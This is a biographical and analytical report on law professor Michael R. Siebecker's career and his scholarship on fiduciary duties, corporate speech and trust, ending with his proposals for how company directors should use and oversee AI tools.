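# Michael R. Siebecker: his career in corporate law and how he came to write on artificial intelligence

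## Education, legal practice and teaching posts

Michael R. Siebecker is a professor at the University of Denver Sturm College of Law. He writes on corporate law, securities regulation (the law on issuing and trading shares and other investments, and on what companies must disclose to investors) and corporate speech (what companies say in public, including their political spending). He practiced law in New York before teaching it and holds a doctorate in political science. Since 2019 he has published a series of articles on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the duties of company directors and the political rights of corporations.

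Corporate law bears on AI because corporations build most of the leading AI systems and use them heavily. When a company releases a model or hands a decision to software, its directors and officers are bound by legal duties much older than AI. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a lecture for a conference in Hamburg, illustrates this with Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit over the AI company OpenAI that began in 2024. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two of OpenAI's founders, disagreed about how to build a very powerful technology, and in court they argued over charitable purpose, fiduciary obligation and corporate control.

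Most of the dates in Siebecker's career come from his own CV (Siebecker, 2025). The university and the website Just Security publish shorter biographies that agree with the CV but leave out the jobs he held between his law firm and his post in Florida, so the CV is this report's only source for those jobs.

### Yale, Columbia and Cravath

Siebecker earned his BA at Yale, magna cum laude and with distinction in political science. His CV gives no years for his degrees, but his entry in Justia's lawyer directory, *Michael Robert Siebecker*, dates the BA to 1991.

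At Columbia he earned a JD (the standard American law degree, normally three years), an LLM (a master's degree in law) and a PhD in political science. His University of Denver faculty page, *Michael Siebecker*, also lists an MPhil. He was a James Kent Scholar and a Harlan Fiske Stone Scholar, the law school's two honors for high grades, and submissions editor of its journal of transnational law. He also held two fellowships in political science. If he went straight from Yale to law school, he would have finished the JD in 1994, the year he started at a law firm. That date is only an inference, and the sources give no date for the doctorate.

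From autumn 1993 to spring 1994, Siebecker worked as a mediator, handling neighborhood disputes at a community center in Harlem and conflicts between parents and children in the Bronx. In autumn 1994 he joined Cravath, Swaine & Moore, a New York law firm that mostly serves large companies.

Until the spring of 1997 he worked in litigation, arguing motions and drafting trial and appellate briefs in securities, corporate governance, product liability, environmental and First Amendment (free speech) matters. In the only matter he describes in his CV, he helped represent the chief counsel and the spokesperson of New York's governor, George Pataki, over their advocacy of a 1996 bond act for clean water and air, and their side won.

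He then moved to the firm's corporate department, where he worked until the autumn of 1998. He negotiated and drafted agreements for several acquisitions and for numerous "registered and unregistered securities offerings." Securities are tradable investments such as shares and bonds, and offerings like these are a large part of what securities regulation covers. Most American securities law comes from two federal statutes. The Securities Act of 1933 governs the sale of new securities. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governs later trading and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that enforces both statutes.

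Both statutes work mainly through disclosure. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must register the offering with the SEC and give buyers a document describing its business, finances and risks. The SEC does not judge whether the shares are a good buy, so a company may sell a bad investment if it describes the investment honestly. An unregistered offering relies on an exemption, typically because the buyers are institutions or wealthy people whom Congress and the SEC expect to look after themselves. Once its shares trade publicly, the company must file annual and quarterly reports. The law also forbids fraud, including insider trading, which is trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty. State corporate law mostly governs how a company runs itself internally.

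### Arbitration, appeals and first teaching posts

Siebecker's CV lists no job between the autumn of 1998 and the autumn of 2001. From then until the spring of 2005 he was an arbitrator for the National Association of Securities Dealers, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, which has since become part of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. People who open a brokerage account in the United States usually give up their right to sue and agree to take disputes to arbitration instead. His cases involved investors, securities firms and the firms' employees, and covered the management and sale of stocks, bonds, options and mutual funds, as well as contract and employment disputes.

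He held two other posts during this time. He taught political science as an adjunct assistant professor at Hunter College, part of the City University of New York, from spring 2002 to spring 2004. He was also an appellate administrative law judge at New York City's Environmental Control Board from autumn 2002 to spring 2004, handling appeals from first-level decisions under the city's environmental, health, building and landmark laws. In spring 2003, while he had all three jobs, he co-drafted a brief to the US Supreme Court for a group of "socially responsible" investment firms in Nike v. Kasky, a case on commercial speech.

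His first law school post was at Hofstra University on Long Island, where he was associate professor of law from the autumn of 2004 to the autumn of 2005. His CV lists his next job as starting in the summer of 2005, so the two entries overlap slightly.

### Florida, St. Louis and the corporate law courses

That next job was at the University of Florida College of Law in Gainesville. He started as an assistant professor, became associate professor in the summer of 2008 and full professor in the summer of 2011. He spent the academic year 2008–09 as a visiting professor at Washington University in St. Louis. Siebecker's CV lists his courses at Florida, at Washington University and later at Denver, and they overlap a good deal:

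| School | Courses |
|---|---|
| Florida (2005–2012) | Advanced Corporate Law; Corporate Governance; Corporate Social Responsibility; Corporations; Equality & the Law; Unincorporated Business Enterprises |
| Washington University (2008–2009) | Advanced Corporate Law; Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs; Corporations |
| Denver (since 2012) | Advanced Corporate Law; Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs; Corporate Social Responsibility; Corporations; Jurisprudence; Mergers & Acquisitions |

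Corporations, the basic course, starts with a division of roles. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger, but do not run the business. The directors form a board, which sets the company's direction and hires and supervises the officers. The officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, run the company from day to day. In a family firm, the same three people may fill every role. In a large listed company, many thousands of shareholders entrust their money to managers they will never meet, so they need some protection against managers who are lazy or enrich themselves at the company's expense.

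Fiduciary duties are the legal duties of care and loyalty that directors and officers owe to the corporation and its shareholders. The duty of care requires them to gather the important information reasonably available to them and think about it before they act. The duty of loyalty requires them to serve the interests of the corporation and its shareholders rather than their own. A director who gets the company to rent a warehouse she owns at twice the market price breaches the duty of loyalty, even if she prepared the lease carefully.

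Some accounts, including Anschuetz's University of Denver news article about Siebecker, *How a DU Expert Is Tackling AI and Corporate Power*, list good faith as a third duty. The Delaware Supreme Court treated it as part of the duty of loyalty in Stone v. Ritter (2006), and Delaware's view matters a lot because most large American public companies are incorporated there. The same case confirmed that directors must try in good faith to monitor the company for wrongdoing and serious risk. This oversight duty is also called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 Delaware case.

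A shareholder who sues over a bad business decision usually loses because of the business judgment rule. Under this rule, courts do not judge whether a decision was wise if the directors had no personal stake in it, informed themselves and honestly believed they were acting for the company.

Kamin v. American Express, a 1976 New York case, shows how far this goes. American Express had paid $29.9 million for shares in another financial firm, and their value had fallen to about $4 million. By selling them, it could have claimed a tax loss worth roughly $8 million. The board gave up that saving and distributed the shares to its own shareholders as a dividend, partly because a sale would have reduced the company's reported profits. The directors had met, considered the tax argument and rejected it, and the court dismissed the case.

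The usual defense of the rule is that judges are not business experts and see a decision only after it has gone wrong. Directors who had to pay for every failed venture would also avoid risks that shareholders would like them to take, because shareholders can spread their money over many companies.

The protection depends on how directors reach a decision, as the Delaware Supreme Court made clear in Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railcars, had approved its sale after a two-hour meeting, based on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. They had seen no valuation study and had not read the merger agreement. Although the price was well above the market price of the shares, the court held the directors grossly negligent, and so unprotected by the rule, because they had not informed themselves. In 1986, Delaware's legislature responded by letting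 companies exempt directors in their charters from damages for breaches of the duty of care, and most large companies did so. The exemption does not cover breaches of loyalty or acts in bad faith.

Siebecker thinks the result is too lenient. He told Anschuetz that the present framework gives managers "unbelievable leeway" and detaches their decisions from real shareholder interests. In Just Security's *Revitalizing Corporate Governance for the Quantum Age*, he wrote that directors largely escape liability for errors of judgment, even very damaging ones, unless they decided in a grossly negligent way or utterly failed to monitor the company. This is a fairly standard description of the law. It is more debatable whether the leeway is a fault, since the case for the rule rests on that freedom to take risks. His worry about AI starts here, because managers who answer to so few people will also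 decide how companies use it.

Several of the other courses extend the same material. Agency is the law on one person acting for another, and many of a director's duties resemble an agent's. Partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs) are businesses that are not corporations. Partners in an ordinary partnership are personally liable for its debts, while the owners of an LLC generally are not and can set most of its management rules by contract. Mergers & Acquisitions covers the buying and selling of whole companies, which gives rise to disputes like Van Gorkom. Corporate Social Responsibility covers what a company owes to its stakeholders, meaning the people it affects, such as workers, customers and communities, whether or not they own shares. In 2007 a University of Florida committee gave Siebecker $5,000 to develop teaching cases on international companies that adopt environmental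 sustainability as a business goal. Jurisprudence, which he added at Denver, is the philosophy of law.

Securities regulation is not among these courses in either Siebecker's 2025 CV or an earlier version with the same course lists. Basic corporations courses often include some of it, especially insider trading, so his students may well have studied it there. He has worked in the field through offerings and lawsuits at Cravath, three and a half years of arbitration, and his research. Two of his articles, from 2006 and 2014, have "Securities Regulation" in the title, and in 2007 he gave a talk on securities regulation and corporate "greenwash" (misleading claims about a company's environmental record). The University of Denver lists securities regulation among his main research areas, but not among his specializations on the same page.

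### Denver

Siebecker moved to Denver as a full professor in the summer of 2012. *Law School Lateral Hiring* (2012), a list of people changing schools that year on the law professors' blog The Faculty Lounge, independently records his move from Florida to Denver. No available source gives his reason for moving.

He has since chaired the law school's promotion and tenure committee and its appointments committee, and colleagues have elected him to the faculty senate. In 2015 he received a $3,000 grant from the law school to study how corporate apologies affect investors and consumers. In spring 2022 he joined the board of the Colorado Judicial Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for judicial independence, excellence and diversity, and in autumn 2023 he became a fellow of the American Bar Association.

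Since autumn 2020, he has also been Maxine Kurtz Faculty Research Scholar. The University of Denver's *Named Faculty Positions at Denver Law* describes the position as support for initiatives that strengthen the law school and its leadership over the long term, and lists a colleague, Sarah Schindler, under the same title. He still held both this position and his professorship in 2026, when Columbia Law School's blog on corporations published his post *How Fiduciary Duty May Change in the Age of Quantum AI*. He had published his first article on AI in 2019, after about fourteen years of teaching corporate law.

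## Trust, corporate speech and dialogue: his work before AI

In *Cookies and the Common Law* (2003), the earliest publication on his CV, Siebecker asked whether internet advertisers commit trespass when they store cookies on people's computers. Cookies are small text files that help advertisers track what people do online. DoubleClick, then the largest internet advertising firm, was sending out more than 60 billion ads a month and had compiled perhaps 100 million user profiles. In 2001 a federal court in New York had dismissed claims against it under federal privacy and hacking statutes. Siebecker instead proposed using trespass to chattels, an old judge-made rule against deliberately interfering with someone's movable property. He thought the case for holding DoubleClick liable was very strong.

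The trespass argument soon became weaker, at least in California. In June 2003, a month after the article appeared, the state's supreme court held in Intel v. Hamidi that unwanted emails are not this kind of trespass unless they damage the computer or impair how it works. A cookie, which is a small text file, rarely does either. Siebecker kept the broader idea that judge-made rules can adapt to new practices faster than statutes can, and he cited the cookies article for it in 2009.

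That same spring he worked on the Supreme Court brief in Nike v. Kasky. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, had sued Nike in 1998 over its replies to reports of sweatshop conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. The replies appeared in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university officials. Kasky said some of these statements were false and broke California's false advertising laws. The state could punish false statements if they were commercial speech, but the First Amendment would protect them much more strongly if they were part of a political debate about globalization.

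California's supreme court ruled, by four votes to three, that Nike's statements were commercial speech. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal and heard arguments, but dismissed the case in June 2003 without deciding it. The two sides settled that September, with Nike agreeing to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factory conditions. Siebecker's clients were investment firms that choose shares partly by how companies behave, so they had an interest in whether companies' statements about their conduct are true.

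### Free speech and disclosure rules

The Supreme Court has two lines of cases on what companies may say. Under the commercial speech cases, which mostly concern advertising, governments may ban misleading claims and require companies to publish facts. Under the political speech cases, companies have much the same protection as citizens. Siebecker worried about statements that are both commercial and political.

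A clothing company might tell investors that its suppliers pay decent wages and that this shows new labor laws are unnecessary. The wage claim matters to anyone buying the shares, while the remark about labor laws is political. If that remark gives the whole statement the stronger protection, the company could mislead investors about wages without penalty. In a 2006 article in the William and Mary Law Review, Siebecker argued that fully protecting such mixed statements would undo some of the most important parts of securities law.

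He later extended the warning to food and drug law, employment law and workplace safety rules in *A New Discourse Theory of the Firm After Citizens United* (2010). A California appeals court had already accepted a drug maker's argument that its allegedly false statements in lobbying and public relations were political speech. He also cited a satellite television company that escaped a racketeering claim over thousands of demand letters. That example fits less well, because the court relied on the right to petition the courts, which applied whether or not the letters were political.

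Siebecker proposed an "institutional" approach to the First Amendment, under which courts could justify limits on corporate speech in certain important settings, mainly the securities market. That market works badly if investors cannot rely on what companies tell them, so a court could enforce disclosure rules there even when a statement is partly political. The same company would keep its broader freedom of speech in a newspaper column.

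Siebecker set out to give this a theoretical foundation in *Building a "New Institutional" Approach to Corporate Speech* (2008). He took concepts from political science, sociology and economics as well as law, and promised a third article that would use new data to solve a pressing corporate speech problem.

The approach has some support in existing law, since the Supreme Court allows tighter limits on speech in schools, prisons and the armed forces. Siebecker complained that the Court had never properly explained which settings qualify. His own approach has the same problem, because somebody has to choose the settings, and a government that dislikes what companies are saying has a reason to choose too many.

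A Massachusetts trial court quoted the 2006 article in Bulldog Investors v. Galvin (2007), as Siebecker notes in his CV. In that case, a hedge fund group argued that the state's rules against advertising unregistered securities to the general public violated its freedom of speech. The state's highest court rejected the argument in 2011. The quotation shows that a judge found the article useful, but not that the court adopted its theory. Other courts have been more receptive to companies' free speech claims. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of an SEC rule that made companies say whether their products might contain minerals that finance war in central Africa, on the ground that it forced them to speak.

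### Encapsulated trust

In *Trust & Transparency* (2009), Siebecker approached misleading company statements as a question of directors' duties. Some shoppers and investors will pay more to a company that treats its workers or the environment well. Suppose a shopper would pay $5 extra for a shirt made by well-paid workers, and the better wages add $3 to its cost. Both sides can gain. But the shopper cannot see the factory, so the company can announce the wages, collect the $5 and never spend the $3. Once shoppers suspect this, they stop paying extra, even to honest companies.

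Siebecker described this as a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties who would both gain by cooperating but are each tempted to cheat. Disclosure rules ought to prevent the cheating, but he found them too inconsistent to do so and too slow to keep up with changes in what investors want to know.

He proposed a duty of disclosure based on trust instead, and took his account of trust from the philosopher Russell Hardin. On Hardin's account, called encapsulated trust, I trust you if I can rationally expect you to be motivated to take my interests into account. Siebecker wrote that he was taking the idea for a "test drive" and did not claim that it was better than every other account. He repeated it, with fuller examples, in *Making Corporations More Humane Through Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It has six tenets:

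1. Trust is a form of agency. The person I trust acts on my behalf, and something must motivate that person to serve me.
2. Trust belongs to a specific context. In Hardin's example, I may trust you to repay the price of a coffee but not thousands of dollars for a house.
3. Trust requires a rational expectation about motives. I can be sure that The Washington Post will publish a paper tomorrow, but that is only a prediction unless I have grounds to think it does so with my interests in mind.
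4. The interests and motives need not be rational themselves. Love, faith or loyalty will do. Siebecker added in 2019 that I may not have stated my interests, or even know them.
5. Trust does not require intimacy. Imagine a lecturer with 500 students who can get a raise only if they rate the class as entertaining, with an average of at least 4.5 out of 5. A student who has never met the lecturer can still trust the lecturer to try to entertain.
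6. Both sides need competence. I must be able to judge your motives, and you must be able to do the job. Siebecker could not trust his brother as a lifeguard if his brother could not swim.

His longest example is a holiday in Moscow. Three friends, Michael, John and Adrienne, have one day left, and John is planning it. Michael asks to visit the Tretyakov Gallery, and Adrienne asks for a market or a botanical garden. John does some research and takes them to the Novodevichy Cemetery, where famous Russians are buried under monumental tombstones, with gardens and markets nearby. Michael complains that John never does what he wants.

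Siebecker says Michael can still trust John because he has evidence about John's motives. John asked both friends what they wanted, knows them well, has planned good outings before and takes pride in doing so. If John had ignored their wishes on every earlier trip, the same cemetery visit would have given Michael no reason to trust him.

The example shows why adding unstated interests is risky. Considering them let John do something better than either friend had thought of, but it could also let directors overrule what shareholders say they want by appealing to what the shareholders would really want. That is close to the habit Siebecker is trying to stop. His safeguard is to demand evidence, and its effectiveness depends heavily on how strictly a court would apply it.

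Trust in companies raises another difficulty. Hardin accepted that people could in principle trust an institution if they knew everyone in it, or knew that its staff had reason, because of their jobs, to serve them. But he thought it "utterly implausible" that most citizens know enough in practice to trust their government in this way. Siebecker replied with the example of a small town whose police department has a chief, four officers and two secretaries.

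A large listed company is nothing like that town, so Siebecker relied on the law for the rest. Shareholders know that the directors and officers are in charge. If they also know that courts will enforce a duty to consider shareholders' interests, they can rationally expect the directors and officers to do so. Siebecker thinks legal penalties are compatible with trust when they enforce the duty to consider the other person's interests, though one might call the shareholders' expectation confidence in the courts rather than trust in directors.

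### What the test would ask of a board

Under the business judgment rule, directors can usually defend a decision by assuming that all shareholders want to maximize their wealth. Siebecker would require them to show that they had competently considered what their actual shareholders want. Under his approach, the American Express directors in Kamin, who gave up a tax saving to protect reported profits, would presumably have needed some evidence that their shareholders preferred higher reported profits to the tax saving.

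His own example from 2009 is the job website Monster.com. That January, five days after learning that hackers had broken into its customer databases, the company quietly posted a notice of the breach, its second in six months. Siebecker wrote that if a shareholder sued, the directors would have to show that they had considered shareholders' interests in the content, form and timing of the notice, following an ongoing dialogue about such disclosures.

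The directors would not have to do what shareholders asked. Siebecker compares them to parents who buy their son a foam football for his eleventh birthday when he wants a real shotgun. The directors would owe no separate duty to workers or customers, but they would have to consider factory wages if their shareholders cared about them. When shareholders disagree with each other, the board still decides.

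Critics have long objected that all such duties are too vague to govern conduct. Siebecker illustrates the objection with two companies. The officers of a shipping firm know that its drivers park illegally to deliver on time, and the officers of a drug company know that its salespeople pay doctors illegal kickbacks. A duty of care does not clearly settle whether both groups have breached it or only those at the drug company. Critics prefer clear statutes, or contracts that each company negotiates for itself.

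The American law professors Douglas Baird and Todd Henderson took the contract side in *Other People's Money* (2008). They argued that courts apply fiduciary duties inconsistently and that lawyers understand too little about corporate finance to improve on investors' contracts. In their view, fiduciary duties are default rules that fill gaps in those contracts and should serve them.

Siebecker replies that duties seem arbitrary only when no clear principle lies behind them, and that the six tenets supply one. He also argues that fixed rules suit fixed preferences, but investors' demands for information keep changing. A flexible duty makes a company keep asking what they want. He accepts that this could mean more lawsuits at first, but expects fewer as the dialogue becomes routine, because a company that takes part seriously has met its duty.

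The second part is stronger. The first mostly replaces a vague standard for what directors decide with a vague standard for how well they listen, and Siebecker concedes that "reasonableness under the circumstances" is no more precise than rationality. A duty about process is also fairly easy to satisfy on paper. After Van Gorkom, boards learned to commission valuations before approving a sale, and they could commission shareholder surveys just as readily. He goes too far in calling the change a Pareto improvement, in which somebody gains and nobody loses. Companies that now profit from misleading claims would lose, and so might directors who must defend more lawsuits.

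### The discourse theory of the firm

A board must find out what shareholders want before it can take their wishes into account, so encapsulated trust requires dialogue. In the 2010 article, Siebecker based a theory of the company on dialogue. He took its main ideas from Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who judges whether laws are legitimate by how people arrive at them.

Habermas distinguishes two ways of dealing with other people. In strategic action, people use threats, money or enticements to get the result they want from others. In communicative action, they try to reach an understanding, and each agrees to yield only to the better argument. Under the rules this requires, everyone able to speak may take part, question any claim, make new ones and express needs and wishes, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. Those who lose the debate can still accept the result as legitimate,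 because they accept the procedure and had a real part in it.

Siebecker turned this into four conditions for company decisions. People must be able to express their own ideas freely, take part on fair and equal terms, get a respectful hearing, and reopen settled questions later. He applies a political theory to business because boards now decide many matters that governments used to decide, and because Citizens United gave companies more influence over those that governments still decide.

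Habermas doubted that companies promote fair discussion, because their wealth gives them far more influence than anyone else has. Siebecker answers that this imbalance is a reason to correct the conditions of debate. The comparison with government is also weak in that unhappy shareholders can usually sell their shares in seconds, which is much easier than leaving a country. Workers and neighbors are in a position closer to a citizen's, but the reform he discussed in most detail gave them no vote.

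That reform was an SEC rule of August 2010, which let shareholders put their own candidates for the board on the company's ballot. Previously, they had to send out a rival ballot at their own expense, which could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The rule covered shareholders or groups that had held at least 3 percent of the votes for three years and were not trying to take control of the company. They could seek at most a quarter of the seats. Siebecker called the rule "a clear first step" toward continual engagement between managers and shareholders. But it fell far short of equal participation, because 3 percent of a company worth $100 billion is $3 billion, and only large investors could have used the rule easily.

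Two business groups sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2011 because the SEC had not properly assessed its economic effects. From about 2015, many large companies adopted similar rules in their own bylaws under pressure from investors, who have rarely used them. This history partly supports Baird and Henderson, since private agreement produced roughly what the SEC could not. But the rare use of these bylaws also suggests that a right to nominate directors does not by itself create much dialogue.

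Siebecker said at the time that the 2010 article was only an introduction. In *Bridging Troubled Waters* (2014), he developed the legal standards and organizational mechanisms for putting the theory into practice. He argued that applying it would make business decisions more efficient and help keep politics legitimate. Managers would have to keep up a fair exchange with those their companies affect, and be ready to change course because of it, rather than simply announce their policies.

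Hardin's and Habermas's theories fit together less neatly than Siebecker implies. The lecturer who entertains students to get a raise is trustworthy in Hardin's sense but is acting strategically in Habermas's. A board that consults shareholders only to avoid being sued would also be trustworthy in Hardin's sense, without having the open discussion that Habermas describes. A court enforcing the duty Siebecker proposes could make directors ask for shareholders' views and listen to them, but it is harder to see how it could make directors willing to be persuaded.

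### The first article on AI

Siebecker presented his first paper on AI at a conference at the University of Granada in July 2019, and the Journal of Corporation Law published it later that year. In it, he describes his articles of 2009, 2010 and 2014 as a series arguing that good corporate governance depends on open, continuing dialogue. He writes that the new article extends to AI an account of trust he had "fully articulated" before. Its proposals for boards therefore rest on a theory he had developed for other purposes.

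Siebecker gives two reasons for returning to the theory in 2019. AI was spreading through many industries and beginning to reach the boardroom, and he doubted that existing duties could guide its use. He also thought the business world had come to share his view of dialogue. Earlier that year the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, best known for defending boards against takeovers, had urged companies and shareholders to engage with each other. Siebecker took this as a powerful endorsement, though a law firm's advice to its clients is weak evidence that boards were listening.

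Siebecker had written about technology well before 2019. Besides the cookies article, his CV lists an encyclopedia entry on the internet and civil liberties (2006) and an article on the duty of care and data control systems (2010). He leaves all three out of the series that he says led to the AI article. The order of publication suggests a long-standing interest in how old law applies to new technology, but nothing he has written about the origins of the AI work confirms that this interest led him to it.

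## Directors' duties to use and oversee AI

Siebecker's work on directors and AI grew out of his complaint that boards can satisfy their duty of oversight while knowing very little about what goes on in their companies. In articles from 2019 and 2026, he argues that AI removes much of the excuse for not knowing, because software can now find problems that directors once had no practical way of seeing.

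### Why boards rarely lose oversight cases

Caremark International, a health care company, paid about $250 million in the 1990s after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to stop the payments. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for corporate disputes, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. The judge wrote that a board must try to set up a system to inform it about legal compliance. Directors would be liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as an "utter failure" to try to set up such a system.

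Stone v. Ritter (2006) concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors because they had set up a compliance program and received reports from it. The court also held that directors with such a program can still be liable if they consciously ignore it, or ignore warnings of wrongdoing ("red flags").

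Because Stone treated oversight as part of the duty of loyalty, shareholders have to prove bad faith, not just carelessness. Bad faith means roughly that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Shareholders also sue on the company's behalf. They usually need detailed facts about the board's conduct before they can question directors or obtain their emails, and many cases end at that stage.

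Courts are especially reluctant to hold directors liable for missing a business risk rather than a breach of the law. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors should have seen the danger in subprime mortgages.

Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) made the duty somewhat stricter. Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety and no regular way of hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 a court refused to dismiss a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. In his essay for Just Security, Siebecker uses Boeing to show how formal systems fail in practice, but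 he leaves out the settlement, which is evidence that the duty can have some force.

He had criticized the law in this area long before he wrote about AI. *The Duty of Care and Data Control Systems in the Wake of Sarbanes-Oxley* (2010) dealt with directors' care over company data after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required public companies to report on their financial controls. In 2018 he and Andrew Brandes published *Corporate Compliance and Criminality*, which argued that Delaware law permits and may even encourage "culpable blindness," their term for directors ignoring crime in their companies.

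The law could have that effect because a board with a basic compliance system that reports no trouble is fairly safe, while a board that looks harder may find a red flag and become liable for ignoring it. Marchand reduces the advantage of not looking, but mainly for risks central to the business.

### VITAL, the algorithm on a board

Siebecker's 2019 article *Making Corporations More Humane Through Artificial Intelligence* opens with a program called VITAL. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, said in 2014 that it had appointed VITAL to its board. (Siebecker's main text calls the firm Deep Market Ventures, but his footnote names it correctly.) The law did not allow software to be a director, so VITAL was formally an observer, but the human directors let it vote on investments. Siebecker repeats a claim that it saved the firm from near-bankruptcy by steering it away from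 overhyped biotech companies.

The evidence for this is thin. The rescue story comes from an online article, "Why Everyone in the Boardroom Needs AI." Anschuetz's University of Denver article about Siebecker says VITAL is no longer in use and may have been only a publicity stunt. In any case, a vote that human directors grant to a program and can take back is much like advice. Siebecker's argument does not depend on VITAL, though. He saw no pressing threat that software would replace directors and was more concerned with how directors would use it.

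### The 2019 proposal

By 2019, companies were using AI to check contracts before mergers, predict risks, screen job applicants and answer customers. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, was using algorithms to find patterns in companies' statements. Siebecker expected companies to respond by using AI to tailor their statements to investors.

A board could use the same AI tools to understand its shareholders or to manipulate them, and Siebecker thought existing duties gave directors no legal incentive to choose understanding. He proposed creating that incentive by basing the duties on encapsulated trust, as he had first suggested in 2009.

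Siebecker predicts that once AI makes it easy to learn shareholders' views, a board that does not try to learn them will almost certainly look grossly negligent and lose the protection of the business judgment rule. To show what is at stake, he cites a market for socially responsible investment that he values at $89 trillion and says will collapse if investors cannot trust what companies tell them. The $89 trillion is the total assets of investors who signed a set of UN-backed principles, so it is a poor measure of how much they invest on moral grounds. He puts investment in the United States that uses some socially responsible strategy at $11.6 trillion.

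The prediction about gross negligence also seems too confident. The directors in Van Gorkom had not read the merger agreement they approved. A court could easily consider shareholders' opinions on factory wages less essential than such an agreement, unless it already accepted Siebecker's theory of trust.

Siebecker's most practical proposal concerns compliance tools, software that searches a company's records for signs of fraud, bribery or other wrongdoing. Boards would at least have to compare a tool's cost with its expected benefit, which could include avoiding the loss of customers and investors offended by a scandal. Directors could still turn down a tool that had not proved its value, but he suggests that turning down one whose predicted benefit exceeded its cost might itself be an "utter failure" of judgment.

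He also argues, less convincingly, for buying such tools even when they bring no clear short-term return. Corporate scandals could hold back the development of AI, he says, so preventing them serves shareholders in the long run. He compares this to paying overseas workers more so that they can one day afford the company's products. But in both cases most of the benefit would go to other companies, and shareholders in an ordinary business have no obvious interest in the spread of AI for its own sake.

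Siebecker also thinks AI could bring morality into the boardroom. Software could help a board learn about people's moral views even if, as ethicists often object, it has no moral sense of its own. Deciding what to do with those views is harder. Amazon kept selling its facial recognition software after researchers reported that it was less accurate for people with darker skin, but Google held back its own product because of similar concerns.

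Siebecker accepts that encapsulated trust provides little basis for judging whether shareholders' preferences are good. He argues that directors must also protect the social and political conditions in which companies and trust can last, and so must think about the common good. This duty is hard to derive from Hardin's account of trust. If shareholders knowingly prefer a quick profit, a director whose job is to take their interests into account has no clear reason to refuse it.

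The article also describes the directors companies will need. White men held about 70 percent of the seats on Fortune 500 boards, and directors often stayed for more than ten years. Siebecker wanted directors who were comfortable with technology, relied on data more than instinct and tried to prevent crises. They would also have to accept constant change and let others in the company make more of the decisions. He warned them about biased software, but boards would also need people who are good at questioning data, which is a different skill from being comfortable with data.

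### The 2026 proposal

*Quantum AI and the Future of Corporate Law* appeared in the Cardozo Law Review in 2026. In his summary of it for Columbia Law School's blog, Siebecker does not mention encapsulated trust. He argues that the law excused directors for knowing little when information was scarce, and that it should expect more now that companies have huge amounts of data and software to analyze it. He would replace the tests for both care and oversight:

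| Duty | Present test | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Care in making decisions | Gross negligence | "Reasonable tech-enabled diligence": directors use the tools reasonably available, consider them, or have a sound reason for declining |
| Oversight of the company | "Utter failure" to set up a reporting system, or conscious disregard of the system or its red flags | "Proactive oversight": directors engage with what the system reports and respond to credible warnings |

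Under Siebecker's proposal, courts would not require any particular product, and they would expect less of a small private firm than of a multinational. Directors would not be liable merely because an AI system had failed to predict some harm. He also proposes safe harbors, rules that protect people who take specified steps. To qualify, directors would have to make a good-faith effort to understand the relevant technology, take expert advice, adopt reasonable monitoring systems and record their discussions. In Just Security, he adds that they should audit their tools periodically.

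Part of his case comes from behavioral economics, the study of how people's decisions depart from rationality. Directors can be overconfident, defer too readily to managers and discount information that contradicts what the board wants to believe. They can also find it uncomfortable to disagree with successful colleagues. Software does not remove these weaknesses, but if it records a warning that a plan relies on unrealistic sales figures, the board will find that harder to ignore than a director's private doubt.

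His examples support the proposed oversight test better than the proposed test for care. He writes that the boards of Enron, WorldCom, Volkswagen and Boeing had the information but did not engage with it. If so, a new tool might have given them more information without making them use it. A duty to respond to warnings addresses that problem more directly than a duty to consider buying software.

Delaware's charter exemptions are another obstacle. A stricter duty of care would rarely make directors of large companies pay damages unless the legislature also narrowed these exemptions. Breaches of the oversight duty fall outside the exemptions, but only because they involve bad faith. Siebecker seems to allow for this, since he writes that failing to follow up on significant alerts "should weigh heavily in any judicial assessment of good faith."

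### An invented example

Suppose a company's board never considers a monitoring tool that costs $2 million a year, and the company then has a scandal that costs it $100 million. The tool would have cut the chance of such a scandal from 5 percent a year to 2 percent. The expected loss would have fallen from $5 million a year to $2 million, an average net saving of $1 million a year after paying for the tool. Over ten years, the chance of at least one scandal would have fallen from about 40 percent to about 18 percent.

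Under current law, the directors would probably win. If they had a working compliance system and ignored no red flags, failing to look for a better one would not amount to bad faith. They would be more likely to lose if the scandal involved a risk as central to the company as food safety was to Blue Bell and they had no system for hearing about it.

Under the 2019 proposal, the directors would be in breach because they never compared the costs and benefits. They would have a defense if they had made that comparison and had good reason to doubt the seller's figures.

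Under the 2026 proposal, the result would depend on the company's size and how widely available such tools were. Directors of a large company would have to explain why they had ignored a standard tool, while directors of a small one might reasonably say it could not spare $2 million. A board that had studied the tool, taken advice, written down its reasons for declining and kept another reasonable monitoring system would have a strong claim to the safe harbor. A board that bought the tool and then ignored its alerts could be liable even under current law.

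In practice, nobody would know these percentages so precisely. If the tool cut the chance of a scandal only to 4 percent, it would save an average of $1 million a year and cost $2 million, so the directors would be right to turn it down. They would still have a 5 percent chance of a scandal each year, and if one happened, a court would see a $100 million loss that a $2 million tool might have prevented.

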